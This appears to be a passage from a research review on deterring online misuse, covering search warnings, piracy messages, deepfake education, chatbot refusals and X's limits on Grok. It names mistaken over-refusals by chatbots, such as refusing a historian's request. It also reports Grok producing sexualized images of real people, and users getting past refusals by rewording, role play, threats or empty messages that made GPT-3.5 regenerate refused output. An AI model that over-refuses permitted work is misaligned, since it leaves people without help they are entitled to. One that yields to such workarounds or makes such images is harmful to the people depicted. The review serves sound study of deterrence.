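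Reports of this project give two different totals. The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that operated the chatbot, says the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times. WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* gives a total of 4.4 million, which adds 2.2 million warnings from before the chatbot's launch to a count of 2.2 million for the chatbot period by Aylo, the company that owns Pornhub.

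The two organizations' counts for the chatbot period differ by almost 600,000. Scanlan and colleagues think Aylo's software may have counted users while the charity counted sessions. The records from before the launch are also incomplete. Neither total is a reliable count of people, and neither shows how many stopped searching.

The most widely quoted result is that in 82% of the 2.18 million sessions with a warning, only one warning appeared. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity behind the helpline, concludes on its *Chatbot* page that a single warning was enough to deter these users. But this counts as deterred anyone who would have searched only once anyway, and anyone who left to search on another website. The figure could still be 82% even if the warning had no effect.

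Pornhub recognized a session by a small file in the user's browser, so someone who searched once on a phone and once on a laptop would look like two people who had each stopped after one warning. Private browsing could split one person's searches across even more sessions.

The evaluation had no randomized control group, and Aylo supplied no data from before the original warning. The best available comparison is between months with and without the chatbot. About 10.1 of every 10,000 searches triggered a warning in July 2021, before the chatbot existed. The rate was 8.0 in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 8.8 in July 2023, when Aylo had temporarily switched it off. This pattern is consistent with the chatbot slightly reducing such searches. But Aylo had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before July 2023, and some regular users may have learned which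 words to avoid.

Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for information and led to 490 visits to the helpline's website. Helpline staff identified 68 calls and chats that it had probably prompted. The chatbot's impact also declined, most sharply after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing it.

Some users argued with the chatbot. One typed "i did nothing wrong", and another wrote that they had searched for the word "child" by accident. These replies look like denials of responsibility, but some may have been true, because some trigger terms were ambiguous. A few people called the helpline to ask staff to remove the warning so they could keep browsing.

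### Wording on the dark web

Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, compared differently worded warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the Tor network. Tor users are very hard to identify because the network hides their internet addresses. Ahmia already blocked searches for child sexual abuse material and instead showed a page with links to sources of help.

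For 70 days in autumn 2025, Ahmia replaced that page with nine new versions. One was neutral and only described an anonymous self-help programme. The other eight stressed the law, the harm to children, the person's ability to change, or their distress, with a positive and a negative version of each. Ahmia usually showed one version all day, but every tenth day it chose a version at random for each blocked search. Only those seven days provide a properly randomized comparison.

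On the random days, people clicked on a help link after 12.2% of the neutral messages. All eight other messages had higher click rates. The negative message about harm did best, with an implied click rate of nearly 20%. It told people that searching for and viewing such images adds to the harm children suffer.

The click rate rose from 8.7% in the 70 days before the campaign to 15.7% across the whole campaign. Wording can't explain all of that rise, since even the neutral message did much better than the old page. This was probably because the new design made the help link more prominent.

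The share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably differ between messages, and it didn't clearly fall when the campaign began. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about a fifth or a rise of up to about a tenth. Ahmia kept no record of who was searching, so the researchers could not check whether people who saw a particular message searched again. Since everyone saw a warning, the study can't show what would happen without one.

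Google did detect a change when it revised its own warning in February 2025. The old version mostly gave instructions for reporting illegal images, while the new one emphasized the consequences of looking for them and offered confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that got the new version with five that had no such warning. They estimated that the change cut the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points.

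Google did not choose the countries at random, and several of the researchers work for the company. An arrest in Denmark also led to many news-related searches, which temporarily distorted the comparison. But Google could see whether a second search followed in the same session, a much more sensitive measure than Ahmia's daily totals. Neither study could measure whether people continued somewhere else.

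### When a threat makes people want to do it more

A warning can also backfire through reactance, in which people do more of something to regain a freedom they feel is being threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm described reactance in 1966. According to his theory, it occurs only if people believed they were free to do the thing in the first place.

In the simple model of guilt and punishment, reactance adds to the gain from breaking the rule. If *D* is the satisfaction of defying the warning, the person goes ahead when

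*B* + *D* > *p* × *S* + (1 − *e*) × *G*.

Suppose a user values a forbidden output at $20, expects a penalty worth $15, and has $10 worth of guilt left after making excuses. The penalty and guilt total $25, so they refrain. A threatening warning then raises the expected penalty to $20 and the total to $30. But if the user resents the threat and values defying it at $12, breaking the rule is now worth $32 to them, and they go ahead. Without the resentment, the same warning would have made them even less likely to break the rule.

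Whitman, Murad and Cox (2024), in *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages explained by Gender and Attitudes*, looked for this effect in an online survey of 962 adults in Britain. Participants reported how often they illegally watched films or television in a typical week. They then read one of three real anti-piracy messages, or none, and estimated how often they would watch illegally in future. The table shows how their plans differed from their past behaviour.

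| Message | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A university's notice threatening loss of network access and possible legal action | −52% | +18% |
| A warning about viruses and fraud on pirate sites | −23% | +31% |
| An appeal to support creative work | +15% | +16% |

Both threatening messages had significantly different effects on women and men, and the difference was largest among people who already approved of piracy. The appeal to support creative work had no significant effect on either sex. Whitman and colleagues conclude that threats cause reactance in men who approve of piracy, and advise against threats unless the sender can aim them at women.

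The evidence for reactance is weaker than this advice suggests. Men who read either the friendly appeal or the university's notice planned about 1.2 more acts of piracy a week than men who read no message, even though the appeal threatened nobody's freedom. The published standard errors imply that neither difference was statistically significant by itself. The difference for the virus warning was about twice as large and narrowly significant, so the evidence for reactance comes mainly from that message.

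Whitman and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone felt angry or pressured. They suggest that men evolved to resist threats from outsiders, but the experiment didn't test this. A man who said he would pirate more may have been defying the message or annoyed with the survey.

The university's notice was also less believable in a survey than in real life. It was written for students the university had caught, and it said that another offence within 12 months would bring a final warning. The participants knew that nobody had caught them, so they had much less reason to worry than someone who receives such a notice after a real download.

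Results from other piracy experiments conflict on which kind of message works. Whitman and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which threats reduced people's intentions to pirate more than appeals to conscience did, and a 2017 study with the opposite result. In the 2017 study, a legal threat increased intentions to pirate among a "cavalier" group, most of them probably men.

### What separates the results

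The studies differ in several ways at once, so it's impossible to say which difference produced which result.

| Study | How serious was the act? | Could people fear identification? | What did the researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prichard and colleagues | A crime if the picture showed a minor | Yes | Attempts to enter a site |
| Scanlan and colleagues | A serious and stigmatized crime | Yes | Searches, by session |
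| Ó Ciardha and colleagues | A serious and stigmatized crime | Much less, because of Tor | Clicks on help links and total searches |
| Whitman and colleagues | Illegal but common | Little, in a paid survey | Stated plans |

Illegality and stigma probably make a large difference to whether a warning works. Few people think they have a right to look for sexual images of children, so few would see a warning about it as a threat to their freedom. Piracy carries less stigma. In Whitman and colleagues' survey, more than a third of people had pirated something in the past week, and 29% of the men thought it did society no harm. A warning can also remove the excuse of not knowing the law, but this helps only if the person cares about breaking it.

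Fear of identification may explain why warnings seemed to reduce searches on ordinary websites but not on Tor, where a threat to trace someone is hard to believe. However, the earlier Australian experiment suggests that a warning doesn't have to mention tracing to work. A message about the law worked as well as one about police monitoring, although the groups were too small to reveal a modest difference. On Ahmia, the messages about the risk of arrest also raised clicks on help links, so fear may still have had some effect there.

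The best wording seems to depend on the goal. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that in the "barely legal" experiment, messages about illegality kept the most people out, while messages about harm had smaller effects that could have been chance. On Ahmia, messages about harm got the most clicks on help links. They may have worked because they contradict the excuse that looking hurts nobody, but the researchers didn't measure excuses.

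Clicks on help links are also a poor measure of whether people stop. Someone can visit a self-help page and then search again, or close the browser without clicking on anything. Click rates also depend on what else is on the screen. On Google, where search results appeared below the warning, only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a help link, whereas Ahmia's warning page had little else to click on.

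Stated plans are even weaker evidence. In other research by Ó Ciardha's group, people rated messages about self-control and distress as the most likely to make someone seek help. But on Ahmia, messages about distress produced the smallest gains and messages about harm the largest. People may be no better at predicting their own reactions to a warning.

### A warning inside an AI chat

A brief search found no experiment comparing how many chatbot users broke a usage policy in a group that was warned about it and a group that was not. One may exist, but for now advice on such warnings has to rely on related research.

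The closest large experiment inside an AI chat was about flattery rather than misuse. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. It compared three banners above the chat with no banner. One banner only identified the chatbot as AI, another warned that it tended to flatter people, and a third added the harm this could do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

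*Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings that appear during a chat, describes a case with the same gap between opinion and behaviour. After receiving warnings about a chatbot's investment tips, one participant asked it for a day-by-day trading plan. The participant called the warning helpful and said they would consult a professional before acting, so a provider that asked users whether they liked its warnings would have counted this case as a success.

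Another experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), warned people using an AI writing assistant that someone would check their text for signs of AI. The warning was worded mildly to avoid provoking defiance. This experiment didn't test deterrence either, because participants were allowed to use the assistant and faced no penalty if their use was detected.

Warnings are probably most useful when the request is plainly illegal and the user may be acting on impulse. Someone who uploads a classmate's photo and asks for a nude version might stop after reading that making such an image is a crime. This resembles the situation in Prichard and colleagues' experiment, though many people would still continue after a drop from 60% to 40%. A provider that can recognize such a request should therefore also refuse it, and the warning would mainly discourage a second attempt.

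When a request breaks only the provider's own rules, such as one for erotic fiction about adults, the provider can't truthfully warn of a crime. Many users may also think the rule is silly. A threat to close the account could stop some of them and annoy others into looking for a jailbreak. Naming the rule and briefly explaining it seems safer, but the friendly appeal in Whitman and colleagues' survey didn't work either, so a provider shouldn't expect much from a gentler tone alone.

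Unlike Ahmia, an AI provider could truthfully tell users that it has recorded the violation under their account, which may be more believable than a general threat of prosecution. But as in France, the threat will lose its effect if violations have no consequences.

Frequent warnings may also lose their effect, as reThink's warning seems to have done. The risk is greater for a chatbot with an oversensitive filter. A nurse who sees a warning about drug misuse every time she checks a dose will soon stop reading it, and might miss one that mattered. Varying the text could help, as Scanlan and colleagues suggest for Pornhub, but showing fewer mistaken warnings would help more.

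A warning also shows chatbot users that their request was flagged, and a persistent user can keep rewording it until no warning appears. To find out whether the warning worked, a provider would therefore have to check what users asked for afterwards, not just whether they triggered the same warning again.

The provider often can't tell when to warn students and employees, because it doesn't know the school's or employer's rules. A reminder to check the class rules would reach many students who are doing nothing wrong, and the ones who are cheating usually know the rules already. The school can better warn students, for instance on the page where they hand in an essay, though by then the chatbot has already written it.

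## Can education and group norms weaken the excuses?

Several experiments come close to testing whether weakening people's excuses reduces violations. After researchers argued against an excuse, people usually said they were less willing to break the rule. But when chatbots reasoned with Reddit users about their abusive comments, the users' later comments were no better than those of a control group.

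### A ten-minute course about deepfakes

In January 2026, University College Cork launched Deepfakes/Real Harms, a free online course designed to stop people from watching, sharing or making sexual deepfakes. Participants spend up to ten minutes working through three scenarios meant to encourage empathy with victims and learning why some common beliefs about deepfakes are false. The university's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* lists six of these beliefs, five of which resemble techniques that Sykes and Matza described.

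| Belief that the course treats as a myth | Technique it resembles |
|---|---|
| A deepfake made as a joke does no harm | Denial of injury |
| A deepfake does harm only if someone thinks it is real | Denial of injury |
| A deepfake does no harm if nobody shares it online | Denial of injury |
| Celebrities are acceptable targets because they are public figures | Denial of the victim |
| Some people deserve it more than others | Denial of the victim |
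| Making deepfakes is fine if the law doesn't punish it | None of the five |

*The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* reports three studies with 1,080 participants. People who believed deepfake myths more strongly were moderately more likely to say they had watched, shared or made deepfakes, or that they might. As with other surveys of excuses, some of them may have adopted the beliefs afterwards to feel better about what they had done.

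Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake/Real Harms*, tested the course in three experiments with 1,628 people. Belief in the myths fell, but willingness to watch, share or make deepfakes fell only partly. They report that willingness to watch was still lower at follow-ups one week to one month later.

University College Cork's press release, *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), says the course "significantly reduced" belief in the myths and lowered people's intentions to use deepfakes harmfully, but omits that the second effect was partial. In research, "significantly" usually means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the drop could still be small. The press release also puts the number of participants at more than two thousand, perhaps because it includes later tests.

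The fall in belief shows that people paid attention, but not that they would behave differently. Someone who has just learned that a deepfake can hurt a person even when everyone knows it's fake will probably reject the opposite statement a few minutes later, even if they would still make a deepfake of a colleague. The follow-ups are better evidence because people had time to forget what the researchers wanted to hear, but they still measured intentions rather than behavior.

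The course also combines two treatments, scenarios that encourage empathy with victims and corrections of myths. Empathy could increase the guilt a person expects to feel, while the corrections could make that guilt harder to excuse away. Either change would make people less willing to use deepfakes, so a drop in willingness can't show that weakening the excuses caused it. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people only the scenarios and others only the corrections.

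Twomey and colleagues included groups at high risk of using deepfakes. In *Designing Responsibly To Stop Deepfake Abuse Perpetration*, Twomey describes those at higher risk as men aged 18 to 45 who have watched online pornography. Most men who fit that description have probably never made a deepfake, so good results with them would be weak evidence of how the men who trade requests on 4chan would respond. Twomey accepts that reaching such men is a problem and suggests learning from search engines, which already direct people who look for child sexual abuse material to sources of help.

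Schools might reach the people they are worried about more easily, because they can put the course on the timetable. But University College Cork's *Our Intervention* says the researchers have tested the course only on adults and university students, and still plan to test it with secondary school pupils. Flynn and colleagues heard several of these excuses when they interviewed deepfake makers. They also want prevention to address both excuses and the support that men get from their friends.

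### Messages to pirates and employees

Research on software piracy may help explain when people need an excuse. In *Nudging the Digital Pirate*, Hashim (2011) asked 198 American undergraduates to imagine two situations. In one, they were deciding whether to buy or pirate a program. In the other, they had already pirated it and could now choose to pay.

Hashim expected students who imagined having already pirated the program to persuade themselves that piracy had no victim, because people like their beliefs to match their actions. He varied which situation came first so that about half of the students would need an excuse. His expectation fits the theory that people form an excuse after their first violation and use it before the next.

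Some students also saw a message in which an invented software company thanked them for their interest and said that a purchase would help the industry and its employees, raise tax revenue and reduce job losses. The students then rated how likely they were to buy the program. Hashim concluded that the message helped somewhat, with some of the students. In the later published version, which added a second study to test the message, Hashim and colleagues called the message an effective way to reduce piracy.

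Hashim's message appealed to the students' sense of moral obligation, and such a message can't do much for people who feel none. Suppose two people would each gain $20 by pirating a program, see almost no risk, and have an excuse that removes two thirds of their guilt. Without the excuse, one would pay $36 to avoid the guilt and the other only $6. If a message weakens the excuse so that it removes only one third, the first person's remaining guilt rises from $12 to $24, which outweighs the $20 gain and stops them. The second person's guilt rises from $2 to $4, so they still pirate the program.

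If this is right, a message about victims would have little effect on the many students in Ingram and Hinduja's survey who approved of illegal downloading. Hashim's students also had less reason to pirate than students normally do, because he told them to assume they could afford the program.

In *Don't make excuses!* (2013), Jordan Barlow and colleagues compared messages about punishment with messages that rejected common excuses for breaking a password policy at work. On a questionnaire, the two kinds of message were about equally good at reducing people's stated intentions to break the policy.

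The 2018 article *Don't Even Think About It!* compared three messages in a story-based survey of full-time workers. The message rejecting excuses strongly reduced intentions to break security rules, and the message explaining why the rules mattered had a weak effect. Telling people that other employees would not break the rules had no effect. When the story gave the character an excuse, only the message rejecting excuses worked.

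This is the best support for arguing against excuses directly, because Barlow and colleagues varied that message separately from the others. But they tested it under easy conditions. People who read that a deadline doesn't justify sharing a password, and then read about an employee who shares one to meet a deadline, can guess which answer the researchers want. In a real office, an employee may have read the message months before facing a deadline.

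### Chatbots that talked to toxic users

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied what people did after a conversation about their behaviour. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities and invited people to take part if moderation had recently removed one of their comments and a classifier had rated that comment as toxic. Toxic comments include insults, threats and other remarks likely to drive people away.

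Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned some to a control group, which had no conversation. The rest got a message from a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4.

The first chatbots asked people why they had written their comments. Some of the chatbots then told stories or cited the community's rules, and many users found them condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them ask broader questions.

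| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Why did you write the removed comment? | What makes an online conversation productive? Or: what have you done online that you aren't proud of? |
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations in which the user reflected on their behaviour | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations in which the user was hostile | 29% | 11% |

Many users offered excuses, especially in the first wave. One wrote, "I only act toxic to other people acting toxic", which is a denial of the victim. A few abandoned an excuse as they talked. One first described how disgusting the other person had been but, after the chatbot suggested a more civil reply, agreed and admitted having "said something I shouldn't have".

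The second wave looked successful until the researchers compared users' public comments from the four weeks before and after the removal. Users assigned a chatbot showed no significant reduction in toxicity compared with the control group, and moderators were no less likely to remove another of their comments. Users who reflected on their behaviour did not improve measurably more than those who didn't.

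A small effect could have gone undetected. If a third of the users in the second wave had taken the conversation seriously and cut their toxic comments by a fifth, the average would have fallen by only about 7%. Foote and colleagues also suspect that the chatbots had their best conversations with people who were rarely toxic, which left little to improve. The most toxic users were much more likely to be hostile.

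Many participants already knew their comments were toxic, so they had no false belief for the chatbot to correct. Some didn't care, and one enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" without consequences. Others may have sincerely wanted to change but lost their temper the next time someone insulted them. Newer AI models might do better, but the old ones had already held calm and often thoughtful conversations that had no effect afterwards.

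This result is a reason for caution about the studies that measured only intentions. In a survey at the end of the second wave, many users might well have promised to be more polite. But people often write insults in anger, whereas making a deepfake takes several deliberate steps. A person who has time to remember an argument may be more likely to act on it, so the Cork course could still reduce deepfakes even though the chatbots failed on Reddit.

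### What people do and what they approve of

A message can appeal to what other people do or think instead of arguing with a person's excuse. Psychologists distinguish between *descriptive norms*, which are what people in a group usually do, and *injunctive norms*, which are what they approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. For example, most students in a class might disapprove of handing in an essay written by a chatbot even though most of them have done it.

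People who want to stop a violation often emphasize how common it is to show that the problem is serious, but this can give others the excuse that everybody does it. For example, a manager who opens a training session with KPMG's figure for how many employees break AI policies may reassure an employee who had felt uneasy about using ChatGPT.

A 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues on household electricity shows how this can happen. Californian households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began to use more. When the researchers added a smiling face to the same information to show approval of low use, the increase disappeared.

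Whitman and Cox (2025), in *The rising tide of piracy*, tried to reduce piracy by correcting people's beliefs about how common it was. They asked 684 people how common piracy was among others of their age and sex. Most guessed too high, and those who pirated more tended to guess higher. They then told a randomly chosen two thirds of the participants the real figure from a government survey, and asked everyone about their plans for the following week.

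People who learned that piracy was rarer than they had thought did not reduce their plans to pirate, but men who learned that it was more common seemed to increase theirs. Compared with men in the control group, these men raised their planned piracy by an average of 3.7 acts a week. Whitman and Cox suggest that they took the news as permission.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison looks unfair. The control group seems to have included men who guessed too high as well as men who guessed too low. Men who guess low tend to pirate less, and someone who pirated nothing last week can only plan to do the same or more, so their plans to pirate might have risen more than the control group's even without a message. The group that seemed to react badly also probably had fewer than 90 men. It would have been better to compare them with men in the control group who had also guessed too low.

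The more useful result is that people who had overestimated how many others pirate showed no benefit. This agrees with Barlow and colleagues' finding that messages about law-abiding colleagues had no effect. Someone who wants a free film may not care that fewer people pirate than they thought.

Disapproval may matter more. Whitman and Cox also asked whether friends and family would think a pirate was unethical, a criminal or unable to afford legal content. Men who expected this kind of judgement pirated a smaller share of the live sport they watched. The link was weaker for women, and for music there was no significant link in either sex. The researchers think sport and music may differ because people often watch sport in groups but listen to music alone.

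They recommend presenting piracy as a low-status activity, but they did not test such a message. Access to links could also explain the correlation, because a man whose friends all watch illegal streams expects little disapproval and can also get links from them. For AI misuse, the result for music may be the better guide, because most people use chatbots alone.

A message about disapproval also has to be true. A school could truthfully tell pupils that most people find it unacceptable to make sexual deepfakes, since most respondents in Natalie Grace Brigham's American survey said so. A provider that forbids erotic fiction about adults might find that most of its users see nothing wrong with such fiction, and telling them so would undermine the rule.

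The strongest evidence that norms can change behaviour comes from a field experiment on Reddit that J. Nathan Matias published in 2019. In r/science, a community with about 13 million subscribers, he randomly chose which discussions would begin with an announcement of the rules. The announcement made newcomers' comments more than eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, perhaps because they expected less harassment.

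The chatbots that cited community rules did not have the same success. They responded to people who had already broken a rule, whereas Matias reached newcomers before they had written anything. Many newcomers probably did not know that a forum about science removes jokes, so they needed information and were not relying on an excuse. The announcement may also have worked partly as a threat, because it reminded people that moderators remove comments.

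Matias's method would be easy to try wherever people share AI output. A forum for AI-generated art could announce at the top of some discussions that it removes sexual images of real people, then count how many such images newcomers post. The announcement would probably influence users who hadn't thought about the rule more than those who joined the forum to find out how to break it.

### When the group admires the violation

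In a community built around jailbreaking, both kinds of norm favour the violation. Members see others jailbreaking, and they admire those who do it well. The enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed had met almost no criticism. An accurate message about what the group does or approves of would therefore encourage a new member to join in.

Messages from outside the group may also work poorly. In another experiment in his dissertation, Hashim had teenagers play a laboratory game about pirating music and gave them advice from different sources, including a parent, a record producer and a regulator. The advice worked only for a while, and appeals to morality helped most when they came from a parent. An AI company is probably about as persuasive to many jailbreakers as a record producer is to a teenager. Those jailbreakers might listen to another jailbreaker whose skill they respect.

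That person could hardly tell the others to stop jailbreaking, but might persuade them not to publish methods that help people make weapons or fake nude images of their classmates. The group could still admire technical skill but lose respect for anyone who published such methods. Some members might already agree, like the person Inie interviewed who saw a problem only when a jailbreak affected other people.

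Limits of this kind can also become excuses. Groups that crack the copy protection on games have long looked down on people who sell pirated copies, which lets them see themselves as better than pirates. The rules of MrDeepFakes did much the same for its members. A limit can therefore prevent the worst uses and make members more comfortable with the rest. A provider might accept this if the rest is mostly rude poems, but not if it is sexual images of celebrities. Nobody seems to have tested such a norm among jailbreakers.

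Twomey notes that deepfake-making communities share values that play down the harm, and suggests encouraging members to reflect on why they belong. He points to research on people who have left polarized online groups. His suggestion is only a proposal, and Foote and colleagues' experiment shows that people can reflect on their behaviour without changing it. Members who have doubts may also find it hard to act on them alone, like the few who objected in Deon's online group.

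Twomey also wants to support outside groups that work against deepfakes. When sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on Twitter, her fans flooded the hashtags with harmless posts to make the images harder to find. This tactic does not depend on changing the minds of the people who made the images.

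## Do refusals, obstacles and permitted alternatives reduce violations?

A provider can make violations harder or less rewarding by refusing requests, adding obstacles, or offering permitted alternatives. In Britain, blocking one pirate site mostly sent people to other pirate sites, while blocking many at once moved some people to paid services. The number of revealing images on X fell after the company limited Grok's AI image editing, but the published counts don't show where the users went.

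### How people judge a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to each judge a chatbot's responses to eight requests. The requests were worded neutrally, and the researchers told participants which motive to imagine. For example, one participant might imagine wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book, while another imagined wanting the same jokes to offend someone. An AI model had written five kinds of response in advance.

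| Response | What the user gets | How participants judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything they asked for | Best |
| Partial answer | General information without usable details, and no mention of a refusal | Best of the rest, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal |
| Refusal with reasons | An explanation of why the chatbot won't help | In between, and fairly good on transparency |
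| Redirection | A refusal and some safer, related information | In between |
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that" | Worst |

The imagined motive by itself made very little difference to the ratings, and participants preferred a full answer even when pretending to have a harmful purpose. A provider that cared only about these ratings would answer everything. Zheng and colleagues measured perceptions such as satisfaction and frustration, not whether anyone later broke a rule. Participants also had no real use for the answers, so they lost nothing when refused.

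Partial answers have a drawback that these ratings would not measure. Users who don't realize they have reached a limit can't learn the rule from the answer. They may just think the chatbot was vague and ask again more precisely.

### What people do after a refusal

Logs of real conversations are better evidence. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the fact that a chatbot may refuse a request in one conversation and grant an almost identical one in another. For instance, in two conversations with the model Vicuna-13b, the user asked for the same violent gangster speech. The user left after the model refused in one conversation, but carried on after it wrote the speech in the other.

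Kireyev compared many such conversations, held between 2023 and mid-2025, to see whether a refusal made the user less likely to send another message. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early anyway. For one model, a gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked.

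Most users who stayed after a refusal kept trying. Leaving aside empty messages, 58% of the messages after a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics such as role play or threats, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Some GPT-3.5 users sent empty messages instead, which made the model try again. In one set of its conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, and a spot check found that the model often then produced what it had just refused.

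People who leave a conversation may try again in a new chat or with a rival AI. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people seeking mental health support, switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. Many of the requests Kireyev studied may have broken no rule, because the filter for "risky" requests had a very low threshold. Some of the people who left were probably innocent users who went without help. The logs came from research platforms popular with enthusiasts and testers, who may be more persistent than most people.

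How long someone persists should depend on how much effort each attempt takes and how often attempts succeed. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt and *k* its chance of success. A person who keeps trying needs 1/*k* attempts on average, so if they ignore guilt and punishment, persisting is worthwhile when

*B* > *c* / *k*.

Suppose a user values a forbidden output at $20 and each attempt takes $1 worth of effort. They will persist if one attempt in ten succeeds, because the expected effort is worth $10, but give up if only one in forty does, because it is then worth $40. But an empty message takes almost no effort, so it is worth sending even when the chance of success is small. This is a good reason to make refusals consistent, especially for requests where a single success could do serious harm.

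### When the refusal is a mistake

A mistaken refusal can give the user an excuse for breaking the policy later. Suppose a chatbot refuses to summarize a Nazi speech for a historian, and she rewords her request until it works. She has done no harm, but she has learned that the chatbot refuses some requests by mistake and that she can get around it. If it later refuses something the policy does forbid, she can tell herself that this is another mistake.

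In the model of guilt and punishment, her experience increases *e*, the share of guilt that her excuse removes. She resembles the gamers who justified piracy as defiance of restrictive software. Her excuse is also hard to refute because it was true the first time.

Zheng and colleagues' results don't clearly support this prediction. Participants who imagined a harmful motive reacted to refusals even more negatively than those who imagined an innocent one. But the participants were playing a role, and someone who loses an afternoon's work because of a bad filter may feel differently.

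They also found that the chatbot's response influenced what participants thought it *should* have done. This suggests that inconsistent refusals could weaken a rule, because a user whose request is refused and then granted a minute later may reasonably doubt that it broke any rule.

### Blocking one pirate site or many

Research on piracy shows the effect of obstacles most clearly. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three occasions when British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. The pirated files stayed online, and people could still reach a blocked site through a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country.

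| Date | Blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Use of paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | The Pirate Bay | Rose | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 sites | Fell for sites that store files, but not clearly for sites that help people share files directly | Rose |
| November 2014 | 53 sites | Fell | Rose by 7 to 12% among affected users |

Almost everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with those who rarely or never had. In 2014, each extra visit before the block was associated with about 1% more paid streaming afterwards. Heavy users of the blocked sites who hadn't used paid streaming before were also more likely to start.

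The results are more convincing for paid streaming than for piracy. In 2014, visits to other pirate sites were already falling slightly faster among heavy users before the block, so the researchers make no claim about how much the block affected those visits. For 2013, the data covered only ten groups of users, and the rise in paid streaming was no longer statistically significant on the strictest test. The 2014 data cover just three months after the block, too short a period to show whether pirates eventually found new sites. The film industry's trade body helps fund the researchers' programme at Carnegie Mellon University, though Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) state in an earlier version of the paper that they worked without outside control.

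Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked because it made it harder to find and learn to use another one. Someone who loses access only to The Pirate Bay probably knows an alternative, but if every site they know is blocked, they have to look for a new one and risk downloading a virus.

Obstacles matter most when people have a good legal substitute. Suppose someone values a pirated film at $10 and the best legal service at $4 after paying for it. If switching to another pirate site takes effort they value at $2, piracy is still worth $8 to them and they continue. If they value the effort at $7, piracy is worth only $3 and they subscribe. But without the legal service, they would pirate the film even then, because $3 is better than nothing.

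The legal alternatives had also changed between the blocks. Netflix had been in Britain for only about four months when the courts ordered The Pirate Bay blocked, and more people probably knew about it by late 2014. Some of the difference between the first block and the later ones may therefore be due to better legal alternatives. People may also have taken the larger blocks as a sign of tougher enforcement.

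Earlier studies that Danaher and colleagues reviewed fit the idea that an obstacle has to close more than one route. After the authorities closed Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated films, new linking sites replaced it and total piracy did not fall. Closing Megaupload, which stored the files itself, also broke links on many other sites, and sales of big films rose.

The closure of MrDeepFakes in May 2025 seems to have removed one site without stopping users from posting on others. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* compared sexual deepfake posts on three other sites with the trend in other pornography there. One site averaged 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and 4chan's request board averaged about 3,300 more.

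Former MrDeepFakes members are unlikely to account for all of that increase, since the site had averaged well under 200 posts a week. AI tools were probably attracting new people at the same time. The US House of Representatives had also passed a bill against publishing such images a week before the closure, so the researchers can't separate the effects of the two events. On the site with 737 extra posts, the growth had begun before either of them. The study shows that the activity continued after both events, and the researchers found no sign that the three sites were removing the images.

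### The limits on Grok

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and its account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

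The surge suggests that convenience makes a big difference, since other tools for undressing people in images already existed but took more effort to find and use. In early January, Grok was posting about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, while the other leading sites averaged 79 an hour between them, according to researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis, reported by TechSpot. Publicity also contributed, since interest took off after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

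X then restricted the feature in two steps (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026; Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

| Date in January 2026 | Restriction on X | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | No making or editing images with Grok without a paid subscription | Everyone who didn't pay |
| 14 | No editing images of real people in revealing clothing through Grok's account | All users, including subscribers |
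| 14 | No generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | All users in places where such images are illegal |

Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell significantly after the first step. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around the new year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

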